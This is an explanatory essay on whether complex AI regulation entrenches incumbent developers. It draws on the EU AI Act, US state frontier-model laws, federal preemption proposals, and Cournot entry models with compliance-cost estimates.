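# Does the complexity of AI regulation entrench incumbent developers?

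## The question and the AI rules it concerns

Laws that deal specifically with artificial intelligence (AI) are recent. The European Union's general AI law entered into force in August 2024, and several US states have passed narrower ones. Critics often argue that the complexity of such laws protects the companies already on top. Their argument is a chain of four links:

1. The law is complex.
2. Complexity creates fixed compliance costs, meaning costs of obeying the law that stay the same however much a firm sells.
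3. Those costs weigh more on small firms than on large ones.
4. The market therefore becomes more concentrated in a few firms, and stays that way.

Each link can fail while the others hold. A complex statute may be cheap to obey if a lawyer can establish in an afternoon that it does not cover a given firm. The costs may be real but grow with sales, so a small firm pays little. A fixed cost may fall only on large firms because legislators exempted everyone else. Small firms may also bear a heavier burden yet keep their customers, or lose them for a year and win them back. Even if a link fails, AI markets could still concentrate because chips and data centres are expensive. Evidence that a law is long, or that obeying it costs a lot, therefore supports only one link.

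### The basic terms

A small invented market illustrates most of the vocabulary. Four companies, A to D, sell software that sorts job applications. A has 40 per cent of sales, B 30, C 20 and D 10. A is an incumbent developer because it has sold its product for years and has the largest revenue. D, a ten-person start-up in its first year, is an entrant.

Suppose a new law requires every seller to write a report on how it tested its software, and the report takes €200,000 of legal and engineering time. This fixed compliance cost is 10 per cent of D's revenue if D earns €2 million a year, and 2.5 per cent of A's if A earns €8 million. Suppose the law also requires a person to review any rejection an applicant contests. The cost of these reviews grows with the number of applicants, so it is a variable compliance cost, and A's will be roughly four times D's.

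Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Here the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, on a scale from near 0 (many tiny firms) to 10,000 (a single firm). If the report drives D out of business and all its customers move to A, the shares become 50, 30 and 20 and the index rises to 3,800.

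That rise may not be entrenchment, which means a lasting rise in incumbents' market share or in their security from competition. If a newcomer takes 10 per cent of the market from A a year later, the index returns to 3,000 and no one has become entrenched. Alternatively, A might gain no share and still be safer than before, because the cost of the report deterred the next start-up from launching.

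Legal complexity is how hard a body of law is to find, read and apply, while stringency is how much it demands. A one-sentence ban on application-sorting software would be extremely stringent but not complex. A law that only requires a line of notice on a website, but uses nine definitions and cross-references to four other statutes to establish who must post it, would be complex but lenient. Real laws have some of both, so it is hard to tell which one caused a given cost.

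Regulatory uncertainty is doubt about what a rule requires, when it will apply or whether it will change. D faces it if it cannot tell whether its simple keyword filter counts as AI. A patchwork is a set of differing laws on the same subject in different jurisdictions, as when D sells in three US states that each require a different form of notice. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated industry instead of the public, as would happen if A persuaded the regulator to demand a certificate that only A already held. A size threshold is a limit of revenue, staff or training compute below which a rule does not apply or applies in lighter form. For example, an exemption for sellers with fewer than 50 employees would spare D the report.

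Economists often use difference-in-differences to estimate a law's effect. This method compares the change in a group subject to the law with the change in a similar group outside it. If the number of start-ups selling hiring software falls from 100 to 80 in a state with a new law, and from 100 to 90 in a neighbouring state without one, the method attributes the extra fall of 10 to the law. This estimate depends on the assumption that the numbers in both states would have changed by the same amount without the law.

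### Three kinds of firm

A rule can help one part of the AI industry and harm another, so it matters which firms a claim is about. A frontier developer trains the most capable and expensive general-purpose models. An application developer builds products on AI models, often another company's. A much larger group of firms only uses AI. In the hiring example, a frontier developer supplies the language model, an application developer turns it into a tool that ranks applicants, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to recruit cashiers.

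Under EU law, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* reproduces this definition. A deployer is a firm that uses an AI system in its work. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* notes that a deployer that modifies a system may become its provider.

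The EU's AI law requires makers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. Their interests diverge here because the maker bears the cost and the application developer gets the benefit. Duties on sellers of hiring software, by contrast, apply to the application developer and not to the maker of the underlying model, unless it also sells hiring software. Each layer also has its own incumbents, entrants and level of market concentration (HHI).

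### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk and bans those in the top tier. The European Commission, the EU's executive, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces, and untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases. The ninth, which legislators added in 2026, covers AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts ten bans because the legal text puts the two kinds of material in separate points.

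High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones. They include software that scores exams, sorts CVs, rates borrowers' credit or examines visa applications, as well as AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. Providers have most of the duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu lists under Article 16. Before selling a system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, activity logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider then draws up a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark, and registers the system where the Act requires it. The provider must also run a quality management system, keep the documentation and logs, correct faults, and demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers have fewer duties, which are to oversee and monitor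 the system in use and report serious incidents.

The third tier imposes only disclosure duties. Chatbot users should know they are dealing with a machine, providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable as AI-generated, and deep fakes need a visible label. The Act adds no specific rules for other systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games. However, all providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff.

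General-purpose models have a separate set of rules. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing) and it can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of such models must:

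- keep technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results, ready for the authorities;
- give documentation to companies that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they trained the model on.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the two documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 figure. Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission. Under *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must also evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the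 model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that follow neither the code nor an official European standard must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

The Act takes effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU moved some of the dates with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The timetable below combines the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the transition rules in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

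| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties; enforcement of the rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems generating non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material; deadline for generative systems already on sale before August 2026 to mark their output |
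| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys |

The high-risk duties for sensitive uses were originally due on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which postponed them, came into force on 27 July. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the date risked significantly increasing the cost of implementation. The Act covers high-risk systems placed on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The amendments also extended some reliefs for small firms to somewhat larger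 ones.

### State laws in the US

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, all three focus on the most serious harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Only the state's attorney general can enforce them, so private citizens cannot sue. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, not on start-ups that build on another company's model.

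California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's (2025) summary before the vote, large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports about their models, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employee whistleblowers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Like California's law, it requires safety frameworks and incident reports. It also has administrative duties of its own. Large frontier developers must file disclosure statements with the state, renew them every two years, and pay a proportional share of the cost of the office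 that regulates them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's Department of Financial Services may add reporting requirements later.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also starts on 1 January 2027. A large frontier developer must publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and internal use of its models, and update it every year. It must issue a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). From 1 January 2028 these developers must hire an independent auditor each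 year, which neither California nor New York requires. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have been the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI systems, but the state repealed it on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect on 30 June. The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education. It requires transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. These requirements apply to both the application developer that sells a tenant-screening tool and the landlord that uses it. Davis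 Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it. The state's attorney general has until that date to adopt rules clarifying the disclosures.

### The federal debate

Congress could preempt, or override, these state laws, but as of early December 2026 it had not decided whether to. Members have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft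 House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. On its face, that wording threatens the three frontier laws more than Colorado's, which governs decisions about people.

Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm (a duty of care) and would let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It too would override state AI laws.

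The executive branch has acted without a new statute. In June the Commerce Department used export controls, a tool for restricting sales abroad, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations.

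## The case that complex rules protect large developers

People who make this case argue that complex laws raise the cost of entering the market. Before a company can sell a product, someone has to work out whether the law covers it, what the definitions mean and which documents to write. Even an exempt firm may have to pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt. These costs are fixed, so they burden the smallest firms most.

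Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, accepted the point in April 2018, when a congressional committee questioned him about his company's handling of user data. Representative Fred Upton suggested that "regulatory complexity helps protect those folks like you" and might deter start-ups. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Zuckerberg replied that regulation often consists of rules that "a company that is larger, that has resources like ours, can easily comply" with, and that a start-up might find harder. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quoted a similar remark of his in June 2026 in an article attacking new AI rules. Heads of incumbent companies rarely concede this, but Zuckerberg also had a motive, because a chief executive facing new rules gains if legislators worry about their side effects. He was talking about social media, and he gave no figures.

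### The argument from fixed costs

The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, calculates in *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* that a compliance cost of $2 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $10 million. This assumes that both companies face the same cost, which is the point in dispute.

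The institute's evidence comes from older regulation, including the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and US banking and farming rules. The banking example is weak. The number of US community banks fell from 6,802 in 2012 to 4,750 in 2019, after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened financial regulation. But the number of US banks had been falling since the 1980s, and the institute has no comparison group to show how much it would have fallen without the Act. The institute also blames the Act's stress tests, but Congress required those only of institutions with more than $10 billion in assets, and the institute defines community banks as those with less.

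The farming example is better because it measures the burden directly. The Food and Drug Administration estimates that farms with annual sales between $25,000 and $250,000 spend 6 per cent of those sales complying with a 2011 food safety law. Average net farm income is about 10 per cent of sales, so the institute puts the cost at around 60 per cent of a small farm's profit. That is a heavy burden, but the estimate doesn't show how many small farms closed because of it.

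R Street objects mainly to rules that prescribe a monitoring system, a reporting process and a compliance staff, because each of these is a fixed cost. It prefers clear standards of liability, under which a firm pays if it causes harm. Others on the same side dislike that remedy, since a start-up that can barely afford a compliance officer may not be able to afford a trial. *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), by Engine, a non-profit that lobbies for start-ups, criticises several of the year's state bills for exposing developers to lawsuits. One was an early Texas bill that would have let individuals sue, which Engine thought would invite costly litigation in bad faith.

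One can accept this argument and still support regulation. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, accept that a heavier compliance burden can entrench monopolies, since much of it is a fixed cost that large companies can better afford. They still want governments to regulate the most capable models, perhaps as they do public utilities. They argue that training such a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so the market tends towards a few producers with or without rules. Those producers then face little competitive pressure to make their models safe, private or reliable. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among less capable models and see less need to regulate those. They ask regulators to balance effectiveness against ease of compliance.

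### "Little Tech"

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has done the most to turn the argument into a political programme. A summary on its *Policy and Regulation* page describes bad government policies as the "#1 threat" to start-ups and entrepreneurs, which the firm calls "Little Tech". The firm profits when the start-ups it funds succeed, so it has a direct financial interest in lighter rules for them.

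Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, set out the firm's case in most detail. A large company may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers, while a start-up often lacks even a general counsel. Safety protocols, impact assessments and audits therefore take money and engineers away from the start-up's product. Compliance also adds to what it already pays for data, computing power and scarce talent. They add that the rules can make products worse, because a small developer required to assess catastrophic harms may spend less time fixing routine faults that affect more people.

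Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, predict that steep compliance costs on model development will leave a more concentrated market and fewer choices for consumers. Their firm, a16z, still wants states to police harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud, and its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* calls on Congress to protect individuals and families while safeguarding competition.

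Perault and Ramaswamy's main examples now support their argument less well. In September 2025 they named three measures: California's AB 1018 on automated decisions, New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's 2024 AI Act. AB 1018 passed only one chamber that year. New York amended the RAISE Act, whose main duties now fall on large frontier developers, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect. Opponents of these measures could fairly reply that legislators retreated because they found the argument persuasive. In 2025 Virginia's governor vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's, saying it "puts an especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups". Connecticut's chief innovation officer warned legislators that compliance could be a "prohibitive barrier" for people thinking of setting up a business there.

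Start-up groups also worry about rules that don't apply to start-ups. Engine argues that if New York holds model developers responsible for what users do, the developers will restrict access to their models, which will hurt the companies that build on them. The App Association (2025), a trade group for small technology companies, points to Europe, where Apple delayed some AI features and Meta withheld certain models over regulatory concerns. Unlike the entry fee, these rules burden the frontier developer first and affect start-ups as customers, who get a worse or later product. This could harm application developers without increasing any frontier developer's share of the model market. It would strengthen the leading frontier developers only if it also drove out rival models, such as free ones with public weights.

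### A model of entry

The Cournot model, a standard model in economics, shows how a fixed cost reduces the number of firms in a market, and by how much. Suppose n identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' quantities as given. The price is P = a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold, a is the most any buyer would pay, and b is how fast the price drops as sales rise. Each firm pays a marginal cost c for every unit it supplies and a fixed cost F to be in the market.

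1. A firm that sells quantity q earns (a − bQ − c)q − F. This is highest when a − c − bQ − bq = 0.
2. Since the firms are identical, Q = nq. Each therefore sells q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)), and the price exceeds the marginal cost by (a − c)/(n + 1).
3. Multiplying that margin by the quantity and subtracting F gives each firm's profit: (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²) − F.
4. New firms enter as long as they can make a profit, so entry stops when profit reaches zero, at n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1.

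*Static Models of Oligopoly*, a set of lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, reaches the same result in simpler notation.

Now suppose (a − c)²/b, which measures the size of the market, is €100 million, and F is €1 million. The square root of 100/1 is 10, so the market has room for 9 firms. Each has a ninth of the market, and the HHI is 10,000/9, or about 1,111. A new law adds a fixed compliance cost, C, of €0.5625 million per firm. The square root of 100/1.5625 is 8, so the market now has room for 7 firms, and the HHI rises to about 1,429.

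The seven that remain make zero profit, as they did before the law. Each sells 25 per cent more than before at a 25 per cent higher margin, so its earnings before fixed costs rise from €1 million to €1.5625 million. But its fixed costs are now also €1.5625 million. Buyers lose because they pay a higher price, which cuts total sales by almost 3 per cent. The difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay falls from €40.5 million to about €38.3 million. In this example, the law is worth having if its benefits exceed about €2.2 million.

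In *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium*, Corchón and Fradera prove that, for identical firms and under fairly broad assumptions about demand and costs, a higher fixed cost never increases the number of firms or their total output, and never reduces the output of each firm that stays. They also show that concentration is a poor guide to profit. Because the number of firms must be whole, existing firms can earn a profit when the market cannot quite support another. Even with 20 firms, profits of up to about 10 per cent of fixed costs are compatible with free entry.

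The damage from a compliance cost C depends only on its ratio to F, the amount a firm already has to spend. Adding C multiplies n + 1 by √(F/(F + C)). In each row below, the market would support nine firms without the law.

| Fixed cost before the law (F) | Compliance cost (C) | n + 1 multiplied by | Firms with the law (unrounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.2 million | €0.2 million | 0.71 | 6.07 |
| €1 million | €0.5625 million | 0.80 | 7.00 |
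| €10 million | €0.5625 million | 0.97 | 8.73 |
| €1 billion | €10 million | 0.995 | 8.95 |

A small company might build a CV-sorting tool on someone else's model for €200,000 and then have to write a report that costs another €200,000. A frontier developer might have a far larger compliance bill of €10 million, but that hardly matters to a company that must spend a billion before its first sale. The argument that compliance costs act as an entry fee is therefore much stronger for application developers than for frontier developers, although people who make it often direct it at laws on frontier models.

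### What the model leaves out

The firms in the model are identical, so it can show that a law leaves room for seven firms instead of nine, but not that the seven will be incumbents. Incumbents would need some advantage over newcomers, most plausibly that they have already paid some of the costs. Suppose each of the nine firms has spent its €1 million and cannot get it back when the law arrives. Each still earns €1 million before fixed costs, enough to pay the €0.5625 million for compliance, so all nine stay. A tenth firm would have to recover both sums, so it would enter only once the market had grown from €100 million to €189 million, compared with €121 million without the law. The HHI stays at 1,111 throughout, yet the incumbents are much safer from competition, which is entrenchment by the definition used here.

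Differences in firm size alone protect large developers less than R Street's percentages suggest. In this kind of model, a fixed cost affects whether a firm sells but not how much it sells once it has paid. A small firm that spends 20 per cent of its revenue on compliance loses customers as a result only if it closes or can no longer pay for growth. The App Association argues that investors are unlikely to fund compliance programmes and become cautious when they cannot predict the rules. If so, compliance costs that a start-up could survive may still stop it from expanding.

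The model also has no variable compliance costs. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of social media companies, which need more human moderators as they gain users. One 2021 report estimated that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000. Siegmann and Anderljung expect some variable costs from the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight and monitoring of products after sale. Variable costs can also reduce the number of firms. In the worked example, an extra cost per unit equal to a tenth of a − c would shrink the market enough to leave eight firms instead of nine. But a large firm would have no advantage over a small one, because both would pay the same amount per unit.

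Regulation may also bring in customers. An employer can hardly tell whether a CV-sorting tool discriminates, even after a year of use. Siegmann and Anderljung write that when buyers cannot judge quality, sellers compete on price instead, and buyers may lose trust and leave. Rules that buyers trust can bring them back. In the example, nine firms could survive the compliance cost if greater trust raised a − c by 25 per cent. The European Commission has argued that its own law would raise demand by increasing trust, but Siegmann and Anderljung thought it too early to tell.

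Finally, the number of firms is a poor measure of what is good for society. A new entrant takes some of its sales from existing firms, so part of its fixed cost only moves customers from one firm to another. In an example from the AUEB notes, seven firms would enter a market, but three would be best for society. A law that cuts the number of firms from nine to seven does harm by raising prices and adding paperwork costs, but the drop in the number of firms is not a separate harm.

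### One law or fifty

Supporters of this view say the fixed cost rises with each jurisdiction that writes its own law. If three states each impose a different duty costing €0.5625 million on the same national market, each firm's total fixed cost is €2.6875 million, and the market in the model supports only five firms. The HHI is then 2,000, against 1,429 under a single law. The App Association says even lenient laws add to the burden, because a company must still read and track 50 frameworks.

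A January 2026 opinion piece in Fortune argues that the states have "built a moat around incumbents". It uses the example of a hiring tool. California required four years of records and testing for bias, Colorado's law would have required impact assessments, and New York City requires an independent bias audit and its own form of notice. Each jurisdiction also defines its terms differently, so lawyers must analyse the same software three times. The piece also cites PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that closed after its compliance costs far exceeded its budget. Colorado has since dropped its impact assessments, though its replacement law still requires notices and records.

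The problem is smaller than the number of state laws suggests. S&P Global's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025) reports that states had introduced roughly 1,370 AI bills by 10 July 2025 and that 38 states had adopted or enacted about 100 measures. Many of the bills extended existing bans on intimate images or child abuse material to images made by AI, and others governed the states' own use of AI. A company that sells hiring software can ignore most of them. States kept legislating in 2026, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies. But Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that legislators had moved to narrower bills after governors rejected broad ones as too onerous. Narrow laws cost less to obey, although a larger number of them may take longer to find and read.

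A more basic objection is that a firm may not have to pay separately for each law. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a company that has already paid to meet a strict rule in one place may find it cheaper to sell the compliant product everywhere than to maintain two versions. Complying with a patchwork of laws would then cost about as much as complying with the strictest one. The actual cost lies between that and the sum of the costs of all the laws, depending on how far their duties overlap. Under the three state laws on frontier models, for instance, a developer can presumably reuse much of one safety framework, but New York's disclosure statements and Illinois's audits are extra costs that fall on the largest companies.

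Some state laws conflict so that no single product can comply with all of them. Nevada and Illinois generally prohibit AI from providing mental healthcare. Utah gives the provider of a mental health chatbot a legal defence against a charge of unlicensed practice if the provider tests and oversees the product. A start-up that sells such a chatbot must keep it out of Nevada and Illinois, and must document it to use the defence in Utah.

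Perault and Ramaswamy argue that small AI companies have fewer ways to deal with a state's rules than pork farmers do. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, partly because farmers could follow the rule everywhere, keep a separate production line for California, or leave the state, and could pass on some of the cost to customers. A start-up cannot easily keep its product out of one state or raise its prices. A developer that releases a model's weights to the public has even less control, since anyone can use the model in New York even if its licence forbids it. This is a good argument that small companies would struggle to make a separate product for one state or leave it, but they could still follow the state's rule everywhere, as Siegmann and Anderljung expect many companies to do.

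Nobody has established how much the American patchwork of state laws costs in total. The App Association says the full financial impact is unclear. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *The Evidence Gap* that judges who must weigh a state law's costs against its benefits almost never have the data to do it well. This lack of data makes it hard to strike down a burdensome law, but it also means the claim that the patchwork multiplies costs still rests mostly on reasoning and examples.

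The patchwork argument supports uniform rules, which need not be simple or lenient. The EU's AI Act is long and demanding, yet Siegmann and Anderljung note that it could cost companies much less than 27 separate national laws would. In the US, the App Association wants a single federal framework that overrides inconsistent state laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would do this only in part. A safety group objected that it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Start-ups have a different reason to be disappointed, because the draft would bar state laws about model development but a company selling hiring software would still face much of the patchwork.

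## The case that rules are not what keeps large developers ahead

Opponents of the entry-fee argument mostly accept that compliance costs money but doubt that this explains why the same few companies lead in AI. Economists and critics of the large technology companies attribute the lead to the price of chips and to control over data and distribution. Other writers blame uncertainty about the law or Congress's failure to pass laws. Some supporters of the EU's AI Act expect it to help European start-ups.

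### What it costs to compete

Vipra and Korinek list several barriers to entry besides the high cost of training. One company can build several models more cheaply than several companies can build one each. Early entrants have an advantage if they keep spending on marketing and distribution. Data, computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, and intellectual property law protects some of what the leaders know. Intellectual property law is the only legal barrier on this list, and it is separate from AI regulation.

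AI development was also concentrated before AI rules took effect, so the rules may help to preserve that concentration but cannot have caused it. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek found that OpenAI was clearly ahead and that every leading developer had ties to an established technology company. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Google's parent Alphabet had invested in Anthropic. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and California's frontier law took effect in 2026.

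Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A newcomer with that much money would still need chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

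Established technology companies have other advantages. Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data Layered Power* that dominant companies use data to extend their power as AI spreads through search, advertising and office software. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of these companies, emphasises in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that they have enough money to absorb short-term losses while they try out different products.

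*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish think tank Funcas, makes a similar case about Europe. US institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese institutions 15 and European institutions three. US companies hold 70 per cent of Europe's cloud computing market. Funcas concludes that Europe's main problem is a lack of scale, which delaying the AI Act would not fix. The comparison can't rule out regulation as a cause, because by 2024 European firms had already been subject to the GDPR for six years.

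### The entry formula with real numbers

In the earlier model of entry, a compliance cost C multiplies n + 1 (the number of firms plus one) by √(F/(F + C)), where F is the amount each firm must already spend. Published estimates allow a rough calculation of this factor for frontier developers.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, gives a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars for one training programme in the 2026 frontier class. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts a similar figure for the most expensive single run up to July 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Both rely on data from Epoch AI, so they are not independent estimates. A middle value for F is $500 million.

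For C, there are two estimates from opposite camps. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) comes from a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It took the most demanding draft then under negotiation and added up the cost of:

- five extra staff for three months or more to test the model;
- an external evaluation;
- technical documentation and a quality management system.

One estimate put the total cost at about €0.8 million for the smallest models it considered and €1.4 million for the largest. Rinehart (2025), who opposed the RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with the bill as it then stood. Their answers for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours. Even at $500 an hour, the highest answer comes to about $1.4 million.

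Neither estimate is strong. The Future Society called its own sums back-of-the-envelope, and Rinehart's numbers are rough estimates generated by chatbots. But an advocate and a critic estimated similar compliance costs, and a budget of $10 million is about seven times the top of either range, which leaves room for Illinois's annual audits and New York's fees.

With F at $500 million and C at $10 million, n + 1 is multiplied by √(500/510), or 0.990, so a market with room for nine firms would have room for 8.9. The number of firms must be whole, so a firm would leave only if it had barely been covering its costs before. For a market with room for five firms to have room for only four, n + 1 would have to fall from 6 to 5. F/(F + C) would then be 25/36, so the law would have to cost each firm 44 per cent of F, or $220 million.

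F is probably higher than even $500 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. About a tenth of that went on the final training runs of models it released, and most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research. With F at $5 billion, the factor is 0.999. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million over a year.

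The same $10 million would drive most small application developers out of the market. For a start-up that spends $1 million building a hiring tool on another company's model, the factor is √(1/11), or 0.30, so a market with room for nine such firms would have room for two. No AI law costs a small firm that much, but realistic costs are still significant. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance for one high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

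| Developer | Spending before the law (F) | Compliance cost (C) | n + 1 multiplied by | Firms left, from nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research computing in 2024 | $5 billion | $10 million | 0.999 | 8.99 |
| Frontier developer, one 2026 training programme | $500 million | $10 million | 0.990 | 8.90 |
| MiniMax, a year's research computing | $141 million | $10 million | 0.966 | 8.66 |
| Start-up with a hiring tool, German estimate | $1 million | $0.6 million | 0.791 | 6.91 |
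| The same start-up, frontier budget | $1 million | $10 million | 0.302 | 2.02 |

The result for the start-up depends heavily on the cost estimate. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites a forecast that the AI Act will add up to 17 per cent to development costs, which would leave room for 8.2 firms.

People who see compliance as an entry fee can reply that few entrants would spend as much as OpenAI. Denain and Wu point out that if developers spend most of their money finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could get similar results for much less. They also warn that three companies are too few to show how much followers save. Even for MiniMax, the formula gives only a small effect, and MiniMax would pay far less than $10 million if the law exempted developers of its size.

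A stronger reply is that C includes the cost of delay as well as paperwork. Anthropic was spending over $100 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A rule that delayed a release by a month could cost a lab far more than its compliance staff does, since the lab would keep paying for chips while rivals improved. A company with only one model to sell would suffer most. This objection is strong against laws that require approval before release, like the Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models, but weak against California's law, which mainly requires publication and reporting.

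### Uncertainty as the real obstacle

In a Brookings Institution article, *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) blame uncertainty about the rules more than the rules themselves. They consider the evidence mixed on whether regulation harms innovation, but more consistent on the effects of uncertainty. Firms that can't predict the rules invest less or later, and small firms suffer most.

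An invented example illustrates the mechanism. A start-up can spend €1 million now to build a hiring tool, but the regulator has not yet decided whether such tools count as high-risk. If they don't, the tool will earn €1.6 million. If they do, it will earn €0.6 million after compliance costs. The start-up thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

1. If it builds now, it earns €1.1 million on average, a profit of €0.1 million.
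2. If it waits for the decision, it builds only in the good case. Half the time it makes €0.6 million, and half the time it spends nothing and earns nothing. Its average profit is €0.3 million, minus whatever the delay costs.
3. It therefore waits, unless the delay costs more than €0.2 million.

Now suppose the law had set a known burden from the start that cut the tool's earnings to €1.1 million. The average burden is the same, but the start-up has no reason to wait and builds at once. An incumbent that has already built its tool keeps selling in either case, so the uncertain period protects it from a competitor.

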